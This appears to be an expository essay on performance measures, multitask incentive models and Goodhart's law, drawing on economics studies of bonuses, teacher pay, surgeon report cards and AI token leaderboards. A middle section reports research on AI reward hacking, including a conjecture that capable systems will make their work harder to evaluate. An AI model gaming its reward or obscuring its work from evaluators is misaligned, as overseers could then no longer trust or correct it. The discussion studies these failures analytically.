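A proxy that gives the second task half its proper weight loses only a tenth of the value. The last proxy is far worse because neglecting the second task raises the score. For example, when a call centre counts finished calls, its staff can raise their count by hanging up on difficult customers. If the employer set that bonus at 1 instead of 0.4, net value would be negative, and paying no bonus would be better.

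Feltham and Xie used the term "window dressing" for actions that raise the proxy without improving quality. According to Thiele's *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (2007), AT&T once rewarded software engineers for the number of lines of code they wrote, and they wrote longer programs than necessary.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes every performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Averaging more results reduces only the risk, so lines of code would be just as distorted a basis for pay if the company counted them for ten years.

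The angle also explains why a high correlation in past data, like that of the analysts' checklist, doesn't make a proxy safe to reward. Suppose that before any bonus, each teacher splits their time equally between the tasks, putting k units into each, and k varies between teachers. Quality is 2k, and the last three proxies in the table are 1.5k, k and 0.5k. All three correlate perfectly with quality, yet paying by them achieves 90%, 50% and 10% of the ideal, because the past data contain only one mix of work and a bonus changes the mix. Conversely, a very noisy proxy with g = f has a low correlation with quality but still achieves 100% of the ideal for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

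The effect of rewarding a proxy depends on how much each action changes the proxy and how much it changes quality when other actions stay the same. A school could investigate this by giving some classes extra test practice, then comparing their gains on the test with their gains on a fuller assessment.

### Adding a second measure

Under Holmstrom's 1979 informativeness principle, an additional measure can improve a contract when it contains information about the worker's effort that the existing measures do not. A second measure that only repeats the first with more noise adds nothing. The worker does not need to have any influence over the additional measure. For example, results at other schools show whether this year's test was unusually hard. If comparing schools removes half the noise variance, the best bonus in the earlier example with unrelated tasks rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

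The principle is consistent with the case for fixed wages, in which the best contract ignores an informative measure. Extra information helps by making incentives more precise, so it has no use when the best plan is to give no incentive.

Several distorted measures can sometimes combine into an undistorted one. Twice the proxy (1, 0.5) minus the proxy (1, 0) equals (1, 1), which is f. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2016) explains that this can work even if every measure favours the same task, as long as the most biased one gets a negative weight. The drawback is that the combination is noisier. If each proxy has independent noise with a variance of 1, the combination has a variance of 5, and a risk-averse worker will want compensation for that.

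### Judgement by a supervisor

A supervisor's judgement can also offset a distorted measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives the example of Sears, which paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. A manager who knew which repairs were necessary could have rewarded those instead.

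In their model, a unit of effort always adds the same amount to the worker's expected contribution, but its effect on the objective measure varies from day to day. This effect, μ, averages 1. The worker knows each day's μ before starting work, but the firm does not. If the firm pays only by the objective measure, the best bonus is 1/(1 + variance of μ). For example, if μ is 2 on half the days and 0 on the others, its variance is 1 and the best bonus is 0.5. The worker then works only on the days when effort raises the measure, and the firm gets half the ideal value, as it would with the proxy (1, 0) above.

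If the firm adds a subjective bonus, worth b, for the worker's true contribution, the best objective bonus becomes (1 − b)/(1 + variance of μ). When b is 0.6, the objective bonus in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and when b is 1, the firm doesn't need the objective measure.

But no court can enforce a promise to pay for good work if only the firm and the worker can judge it, so the firm could save money by pretending the work was poor. Workers will trust the firm only if it would lose more in future profit by breaking its promise than it would save on the bonus. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that discounts future profits at 5% a year can credibly promise the full subjective bonus of 1, but only 0.89 at 7% and nothing at 10%.

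A better objective measure can weaken or strengthen workers' trust in the firm's promise. If the measure is nearly perfect, the firm could break its promise and still profit by paying only the objective bonus, so workers have little reason to believe the promise. But if the measure is too distorted to support a profitable business on its own, improving it makes the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise.

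Baker and colleagues illustrate the second case with Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Workers earned about half their pay from piece rates and half from a bonus based on their supervisor's opinion of their dependability, quality, output and cooperation. Another example is a composite law firm from a business school case. As the firm grew, partners lost confidence in subjective pay decisions, so it began to use data such as billable hours and fees collected. The committee in charge still refused to publish the exact weights because it feared that partners would focus on the formula rather than the firm's profits. Baker and colleagues present these cases as consistent with their models, but a few chosen cases cannot test those models.

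In the model's main version, the supervisor judges accurately and shares the firm's priorities. Delfgaauw and Souverijn study a supervisor who cares more about some tasks than the firm does. Workers who want a good review do what the supervisor likes, so the supervisor's preferences distort their effort just as a bad proxy would. If a store manager values service three times as much as sales and the head office values them equally, the angle formula gives 80% of the ideal.

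Delfgaauw and Souverijn also show how a firm can use one bias to limit another. In their example, the head office sees only sales, and the store manager cares too much about service. If a salesperson must both meet a sales target and get a good review to earn the bonus, they have to work on both sales and service, and the manager has to take sales into account. This can remove the distortion completely if the manager observes the work well and the sales figures are hard to fake. It fails if the manager's bias is towards the same task as the measure's and is stronger. Giving the review a negative weight doesn't solve this, because the manager could then threaten disobedient staff with a good review.

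Baker and colleagues suggest using several evaluators, as universities do with promotion committees. A candidate can cater to one professor's tastes more easily than to a whole committee's, provided that its members have different biases.

### AI rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that developers give an AI system to an employment contract. A complete contract would set the right reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Designers of AI rewards face the same limits of foresight and cost, and they also have goals they do not know how to turn into a reward a system can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards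 are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

They then apply the multitask model to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but they have much more trouble rewarding it for letting other drivers in. A strong reward for speed could therefore make the car a worse driver overall, and weakening that reward may be better than perfecting it.

Human contracts also have implied terms. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract mentions only boxes, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms that fill such gaps for people. Their robot differs from today's language models, which learn from human writing and can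 usually recognise that breaking the vase would be wrong. But a model that recognises a norm may still not follow it, particularly if its training rewards only moving boxes.

Parts of the model of human workers no longer apply when the worker is an AI system, which receives no wage, cannot quit, and needs no compensation for risk. Setting r to zero in the bonus formula gives a bonus of 1 for unrelated tasks, 0.5 for the substitutes, and 1.5 for the complements. Risk is no longer a reason for weak rewards, although noise can still make training less efficient. Competition between tasks is still a reason, but the tasks now compete for computation, the length of an answer, or the model's capacity to learn. A fixed wage has no exact equivalent, since a model learns nothing from a reward that never varies. The closest option is to train only lightly on the proxy, so that the model keeps good behavior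 from earlier training.

### A proof that some distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the multitask model to argue that developers cannot eliminate reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted. Their main result starts from four axioms:

- Quality has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
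- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that the system acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. If the designer gives a dimension weight w and the evaluation gives it weight v, the system gives it weight λv + (1 − λ)w. Here λ is between 0 and 1 and represents how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to goals that the system shares with the designer. If the evaluation misses a dimension, v is 0 and the system's weight is only (1 − λ)w. The system puts separate effort into each dimension, with diminishing returns.

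Under these assumptions, the dimensions outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would under the designer's ideal plan. As long as every dimension gets some effort, the unevaluated ones get strictly less, and overall quality is lower than it could be. This is because the evaluation adds weight to the dimensions it covers, and with limited resources, the extra effort has to come from the others.

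The proof shows that some distortion exists, but it could be tiny. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the evaluation gives the right weight to one and omits the other, and quality on each is the square root of effort. The ideal plan splits effort equally between them.

| λ | Effort on the missed dimension | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

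The loss could also be much larger, because the example adds the two dimensions together and so lets excellence in one make up for failure in the other. But a research report with invented sources may be worthless however well it reads, like the builder's work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

The assumption that each dimension has its own effort is also doubtful. Checking a source may improve both accuracy, which an evaluator measures, and honesty about uncertainty, which nobody measures. If all useful work improved both in the same proportion, measuring only one would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce neglect of the unmeasured dimension, but argue that some remains as long as the links are imperfect. That seems plausible for most real tasks, though how much remains is again an open question.

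The number of dimensions an evaluation covers is a poor guide to its quality. A single overall score is enough if it lets the system improve in the right direction, as the proxy (1, 1) shows, although Wang and Huang argue that such a score is a poor guide because it allows improvement in only one direction. The practical difficulty is building a score that rewards the right direction. A judge model that cannot detect false citations doesn't provide one, however many other things it detects.

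Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could calculate before releasing a system. For each dimension, it divides the system's weight by the designer's weight, and a value above 1 is meant to predict too much effort. That prediction can fail, because whether a dimension gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. If three equally valuable dimensions have index values of 1.25, 3 and 0.5, with the same square-root returns, the first gets 14% of the effort instead of its ideal 33%.

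Their second result, on AI agents that use tools, relies on a fifth axiom that new dimensions of quality arise from how pairs of tools interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred tools make 4,950, so unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers shrinks towards zero. The arithmetic is right, but many of those pairs may hardly affect the quality of the work, and a falling share of covered dimensions doesn't necessarily mean a growing loss. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that sufficiently capable systems will put resources into making their work harder to evaluate. They leave experiments to future work, but propose testing the second result directly by giving the same model more tools and measuring whether its work gets worse on the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

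## Field evidence on measured pay and rankings at work

Researchers can't easily test whether a bonus harms the work it doesn't reward, because the multitask model is about work the employer can't see. If researchers can measure that work, the employer often can too, and employees who know this have a reason to keep doing it well. The best studies avoid this by inspecting the work in secret or using a separate test that didn't count toward anyone's bonus.

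### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, studied 126 workers at five electronics and clock factories in Fujian, China, who did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks. The factories counted each worker's output but checked at most 5% of the products, and did not record who had made those. During the experiment, inspectors secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

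Each worker went through three rounds, each typically a day long. The first was ordinary work. In the bonus round, the worker earned extra for every item above an hourly target, set on average 24% above normal output. In the control round, the worker got only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers had the bonus round before the control round, and half had it after. The bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

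Workers produced about 16% more per hour with the bonus than with the letter alone, but their defect rate (the share of possible defects that occurred) rose from 1.2% to 1.6%. If the bonus had no effect on defects, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

Hong and colleagues' headline figure is much larger, a 72% increase in defects, and comes from a regression that uses the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added a tiny number to every rate. They report that their results hold when they change that number, but the size of the estimate can depend on it, so the raw rates are a safer guide to how much quality fell.

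The factories probably still gained. If each item can have only one defect, a worker who made 100 items with the letter, 1.2 of them faulty, would make 116 with the bonus, 1.9 of them faulty. That is about 15 more good items and less than one more faulty one. Before counting the cost of the bonus, the gain would disappear only if a faulty item cost the factory more than 20 times what a good one earned. A faulty alarm might cost that much, but a badly packed clock probably wouldn't.

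Almost all of the effect came from workers who normally earned an hourly wage. In similar regressions, the bonus raised their output by 29% and their defects by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum per item, produced only about 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. But they may have started trading quality for speed long before the experiment, so the result does not show that piece rates are harmless.

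The letter alone raised output by 9% over ordinary work, and the regression showed no resulting increase in defects. So the workers could work somewhat faster without being careless, at least when they had no money to gain from speeding up.

### Piece rates with little loss of quality

The best-known success for piece rates is Safelite, an American company that fits car windscreens, which moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) found that output per worker rose by 44%, partly because the new scheme attracted more able workers. Lazear had earlier put the gain at between 20% and 36%, depending on what he held constant, and estimated that workers received about half of the increase in their individual productivity as higher wages.

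Profits rose too, which suggests that any loss of quality cost Safelite less than it gained, at least over the period Lazear studied. One likely reason is that installers had to redo faulty work at their own expense, as Hong and colleagues point out, so their pay in effect depended on quality as well as quantity. Living Economics, a teaching website, adds that faults were easy to detect and that a computer system traced each job to the person who did it. The quality of windscreen fitting is also easier to observe than that of teaching or research, because a customer will notice a leak even though they may not know how carefully the installer worked.

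Workers may maintain quality when managers can see it, even without a financial penalty for poor work. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, Hossain and List offered a similar bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could see, and found no sign that workers traded quality for speed. Hong and colleagues cite three more field experiments in which stronger incentives for quantity had no significant effect on quality. In another, workers on piece rates did better work than workers on a flat wage, perhaps because they expected an employer who counted their output to check its quality too.

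An experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics* shows the same effect within a single task. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees, the academics who assess the journal's papers, to send their reports in on time. The reports came in much faster, and the quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. But their anonymous comments to the papers' authors got slightly shorter.

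### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Prizes for teachers produced a different result in Kenya, where much of the improvement came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 schools that the education ministry had identified as needing help. In 1998 a charity chose 50 of them at random and offered their teachers prizes for two years. Schools won by having the best average results in the district exams or by improving the most. The prizes were suits, tableware, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a typical teacher's monthly salary.

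To stop teachers from raising their average by encouraging weak pupils to leave, the charity gave a very low mark to any pupil who missed the exams. This gave teachers another way to game the scheme, by persuading more pupils to turn up. Pupils who missed the exams got an average of 13 points across the seven subjects, while those who took them averaged 38, so each additional typical pupil who turned up scored 25 points more on average, without any extra teaching.

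By the second year, results under the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the comparison schools, roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 59th percentile. About two-thirds of this gain came from a 7-percentage-point rise in the share of pupils sitting the exams. The drop-out rate did not change, so the extra candidates were pupils already enrolled.

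The other third came from higher marks, but these may not reflect much extra learning. Pupils did 0.14 standard deviations better on the district exams, which were almost entirely multiple choice. On a separate exam with no prizes attached and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, the estimated effect was close to zero. Headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, where teachers told pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in the comparison schools.

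The gain under the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended. Still, the study is stronger evidence of a lack of broad improvement than of harm. The results on the unrewarded exam are consistent with anything from a loss of about 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11, and the difference between the two exams is not statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues also point out that better-off pupils already get exam practice, so a scheme that gives it to poorer pupils may make competition for secondary school places fairer.

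Other bonus schemes have produced both better and worse results. In India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that bonuses raised scores even on unfamiliar types of question and in subjects that earned no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues report that scores in Kentucky rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. They also cite an estimate that 4–5% of Chicago elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased once the tests had serious consequences.

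### Test scores or principals' ratings in Pakistan

A school could ask the principal to judge each teacher instead of using a formula. Andrabi and Brown (2025), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, compared the two approaches in 234 schools in a private chain in Pakistan. In 2018 they randomly assigned each school to one of three pay schemes. Some schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. The rest ranked their teachers, either by pupils' progress in tests or by the principal's rating, and gave raises of between 0% and 10% according to rank. The two ranking schemes used the same scale of raises and differed only in the measure.

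| Outcome, compared with flat raises | Pay by test progress | Pay by principal's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +0.09 standard deviations | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Overall social and emotional development | −0.03 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Test preparation in a 20-minute observation | +0.58 minutes | +0.11 minutes |
| Days at work during the year | +2.4 | +5.9 |

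Test scores rose equally under both schemes, and they also rose on questions from international tests such as PISA, which teachers had no particular reason to drill. The equal gains understate how well rating by principals worked. Andrabi and Brown's final test also counted towards raises in the schools that paid by test progress, so teachers there had a stronger reason to prepare pupils for it than teachers rated by their principals did.

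Paying teachers by test progress had side effects, most of them small. These teachers spent about five times as long on test preparation as teachers with flat raises, but still less than a minute of a 20-minute observation. Their lessons also became somewhat less centred on the pupils. Neither test-based pay nor pay based on principals' ratings differed clearly from flat raises in its effect on pupils' overall social and emotional development, and a gap as large as the one between the two schemes would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The clearest difference was that pupils were more likely to dislike their school or want to leave it under test-based pay than under principals' ratings.

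The principals probably did well partly because they valued some of what the tests measured. When they rated imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' test progress about twice as much weight as attendance or classroom discipline. They also visited each teacher's classroom almost five times a year, about twice as often as principals in the United States, so the results may not apply to schools where principals visit classrooms less often.

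Paying teachers by their principal's ratings had no detectable effect on test scores in the fifth of schools where teachers considered the principal's judgement least accurate. In related work, Brown found that when ratings affected pay, men's ratings were 10% higher than women's, after adjusting for what the teachers did and how their pupils performed. The gap disappeared when the ratings were used only for feedback. So raising the stakes can distort supervisors' judgement as well as test scores.

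### Published death rates for heart surgeons

A published score can put pressure on people even if no bonus depends on it, because they can lose patients if the score is bad. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were.

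Early studies of New York reported dramatic improvements, but they looked mainly at patients who had the operation. A surgeon can lower the death rate among those patients by turning away the sickest people. Suppose 800 moderately ill patients and 200 severely ill patients need surgery. If they all have it, 2% of the moderately ill and 10% of the severely ill will die, a total of 36 deaths. If surgeons refuse the severely ill patients, and a quarter of those patients die without surgery, the total rises to 66 deaths, even though the death rate among patients who had surgery falls from 3.6% to 2%.

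*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so publishing surgeons' results should not affect who arrives at the hospital. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania between 1987 and 1994 with changes in other states. Once the results were public, surgeons performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly among the sickest patients.

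According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, publishing the report cards also led a larger proportion of the sicker heart patients to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication was harmful overall, at least in the short run.

This fits what doctors said at the time. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the published results, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

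Risk adjustment did not prevent this, partly because surgeons know more about their patients than the database records. Even a surgeon who trusts the adjustment to be right on average may worry that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation. Less skilled surgeons have another reason to avoid hard cases. If skill matters most for the sickest patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthier ones will look almost as good as a strong one.

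The main uncertainty is whether New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as other states. The study also ends soon after publication began, so it could have missed slower improvements. Dranove and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some New York hospitals and surgeons took steps to improve their care.

### Job-training targets

People can also raise a score by changing how or when they report results. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied this in a US government job-training programme that rewarded local agencies for meeting targets. For example, an agency that had already missed its target for the year might report all its remaining failures at once so that they wouldn't count against it the next year.

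Courty and Marschke found that moving numbers from one year to another in this way harmed the programme's true goal, perhaps because it took up time that staff could have spent on training.

People usually hide gaming, so in *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke proposed detecting it indirectly, by comparing the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the measure starts to count. They take a fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming, and they found one in data from a public organisation. The test requires a separate record of the true goal, and it could miss gaming that everyone does equally. For example, if every agency used paperwork to add ten points to its score, the correlation would stay the same.

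### Ranking employees by AI tokens

In 2026 Amazon withdrew an internal leaderboard that tracked AI use in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. *What is Tokenmaxxing* (Mousicos, 2026) describes employees in Silicon Valley using as much AI as possible to impress their managers and colleagues, which became known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon shut the leaderboard down because of this practice, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026).

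In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting their employees' AI use as the bills grew. Companies often pay for AI by the token, so an employee who inflates their token count also spends the employer's money.

A token count measures an input, so it can rise without any increase in output. A Safelite installer could raise the installation count only by fitting another windscreen, and a Kenyan teacher at least had to get another pupil to sit the exam. An engineer can raise a token count by asking an AI model to write the same program ten times and then deleting every version. In the multitask model, this raises the proxy without improving quality, and the company is worse off because it pays for the tokens.

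Token counts may still help a company track how its use of AI is spreading, for instance to find teams that need training, as long as employees don't think a high count will make them look productive.

In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Tech Times' *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that Amazon now wants engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, and warned that using token counts as targets could raise costs and complexity without improving results. The company still expects AI to be central to software development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

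The new guidance gives engineers a better goal, but it is harder to measure. Many people contribute to a piece of software, so it is hard to tell how much one engineer's use of AI helped customers. As Tilo's headline indicates, the AI metrics still count. Some engineers will probably keep inflating their usage if they believe a manager will look at it.

This episode is weaker evidence than the experiments. Without a comparison group or a measure of the engineers' work, we can't tell how much effort they wasted, or whether some became better at using AI while raising the count.

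### What the studies have in common

Rewarding a measure usually raised it. The harm to other aspects of the work depended heavily on whether anyone would notice poor work and know who did it. The Chinese workers made more defects when nobody could trace the defects to them, and the referees wrote less when they were anonymous, but Safelite's installers had to correct their own mistakes. An employer who wants to reward quantity may be able to protect quality by inspecting a sample of the work and recording who did it, even if quality doesn't affect pay.

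Inspection is less useful when people can raise a score without changing how they work. Surgeons could choose different patients, training agencies could change their reports, and Kenyan teachers could get more students to take the exam. Before tying rewards to a measure, an employer should ask what people might neglect and how they could raise the score without doing better work.

These studies can detect harm only in what researchers chose to measure, so an experiment that finds no loss of quality may have missed a loss elsewhere. Hong and colleagues' inspectors could find a badly assembled clock, but not one that would stop working after three years. Andrabi and Brown asked pupils about school and learned that they disliked it. If they had looked only at test scores, they would have found no difference between the two pay schemes.

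Most of the experiments were also short. The Chinese bonus typically lasted one day and the Pakistani scheme one year, which gives people little time to learn how to exploit a measure. In Kenya, the gain under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, as teachers came to understand the rules. A permanent scheme can also change who takes the job and who leaves. Safelite's scheme attracted faster installers, but a school that pays by test scores might lose the teachers who care most about what the tests don't measure.

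## How selecting for high scores weakens their link to quality

Rewarding a score shifts effort towards whatever raises it, but selecting for high scores can make the score a worse guide to quality even if nobody changes how they work. An employer who picks the highest scorers gets people who are good along with people whom the score overrates. People now call both effects Goodhart's law, although Goodhart meant something narrower.

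### The original claims

In the 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply because it had been useful for predicting how the economy would behave. The relationships then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart thought that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 partly explained this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces an account in which he says he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line".

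The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim than Goodhart, whose version concerns only the loss of information. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, with a version presented in 1974), he warned that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. The article *Campbell's Law* gives his example of judging police by the share of crimes they solve. Officers may put off recording a complaint until they have solved it, or press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit, which makes the policing itself worse.

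The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, drawing on work by Keith Hoskin, popularised it in her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*, about audits of British universities. She observed that the more people expect students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes between them. Her wording drops Goodhart's "tend to", so it is too strong. The Pakistani schools that paid teachers by test progress made the tests a target, but pupils still did better on unfamiliar questions.

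### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for high scores also selects for cases where the score overstates quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are rarely the best players.

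In the extremal variant, the proxy stops working beyond the usual range. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings no longer predict damage as ordinary readings do.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and changes the relationship between the proxy and what it stands for. A company might use past wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Polished prose may be losing its value as a sign of careful research for a similar reason, since an AI model can now produce it without doing that research.

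The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. When the French colonial authorities in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, as *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts.

These categories overlap, since the rat catchers also changed the causal link between tails and dead rats. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was describing. The second objection is fair as history, but no imperfect proxy can avoid the regressional variant, which is also the easiest to calculate.

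### Picking the top scorer

Suppose Q and M follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, and we measure each in standard deviations from its own average. The expected quality of a candidate with score m is then

expected Q = 0.6 × m

The highest of 10 random scores is 1.54 on average, so the expected quality of the top scorer is 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92.

| Candidates | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner | Gap |
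|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap between the winner's score and actual quality grows, but the winner's quality also rises. A growing gap therefore means only that the employer gets less than the score suggested, and is not evidence of harm.

The candidate with the highest score tends to be worse than its score suggests, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and that the score is quality plus independent noise. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.6, the winner among 10 candidates is expected to score 25.6 points above average, of which 9.2 points are quality and 16.4 are noise. The same effect inflates the published score when an AI company privately tests several versions of a model and publishes only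 the best result.

Shrinkage, used earlier for lawyers' win rates, corrects the estimate. The reliability here is 0.6² = 0.36, and 0.36 × 25.6 gives 9.2 again. This is why *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat. But if all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the candidates in the same order, so the employer makes the same choice but expects less from it. The choice can change when reliability varies. With the figures from the lawyers' example, someone who won 64% of 25 cases has an estimated true win rate of 52.8%, lower than the 54.8% estimated for someone who won 56% of 400 cases.

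*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* is more pessimistic, arguing that even weak optimisation of a measure makes people more likely to miss their real target. This is true if missing the target means getting lower quality than the score predicted, but not, in this example, if it means getting lower quality than a random choice would give.

Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality among the people selected. In the same example, it falls from 0.6 among all candidates to 0.29 among the top 10% and 0.23 among the top 1%, because the selected candidates' scores are so similar. An employer that looks only at the people it hired may conclude that the score was nearly useless, even though hiring the top 10% raised average quality by more than one standard deviation.

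### When more selection lowers quality

For quality to fall, something has to differ from this example. It helps to write the proxy as

M = Q + discrepancy

and ask how often very large discrepancies occur. A normal distribution has thin tails, which means that values far from the average are extraordinarily rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, they are uncommon but keep turning up.

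El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens under extreme selection when the discrepancy between score and quality is independent of quality. If both quality and the discrepancy are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality among top scorers falls very slowly to zero. If quality has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail than a normal one, the average quality of the selected group rises and then levels off. If the discrepancy instead follows a power law, average quality rises at first but then falls back to that of an unselected group, because the most extreme scores almost always result from an unusually large discrepancy.

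If the discrepancies between score and quality follow a power law, the worse candidates among those selected can even have higher scores on average. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and discrepancy, quality lies between 0 and 1, the cut-off is a score of 10, and discrepancies above a given size average 1.5 times that size. A candidate with a quality of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to be selected, so the selected candidates with that quality score 15 on average. A candidate with a quality of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9, so the selected candidates with that quality average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5.

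Heavy tails do not weaken the link between scores and quality if quality has a heavier tail than the proxy's error. Exceptional scores then come mostly from exceptional work, and the proxy becomes a better guide to quality as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for cases where the discrepancy between proxy and quality has the heavy tail. If the proxy's correlation with quality is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the rule comes from an approximation for small discrepancies. The rule doesn't apply to the normal case, where stricter selection keeps helping.

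In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow quality and its discrepancy from the score to depend on each other, and distinguish four outcomes as selection becomes extreme.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The score stays informative among top scorers, and average quality rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but average quality still rises to its maximum |
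| Weak | Average quality stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average quality falls to its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "weak" and "strong" by the correlation among top scorers, with zero being weak and negative being strong, whereas the table uses average quality. They therefore call the power-law case above strong, but it counts as weak in the table because quality returns to average rather than falling to its minimum.

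If Q and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average quality of people who score above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where we measure everything from its average. The fraction is the covariance of Q and M divided by the variance of M. When a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, it is 0.2, so strict selection still raises quality. When c = −1.5, it becomes

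(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25

and selecting on the proxy lowers quality, although both tails are thin. The top scorer of 10 is on average 0.54 standard deviations below average in quality, and the top scorer of 100 is 0.89 below. This could happen if graders mistook careful qualifications for weakness. Each extra point of quality lowers the discrepancy by 1.5 points on average, so better work gets a lower score.

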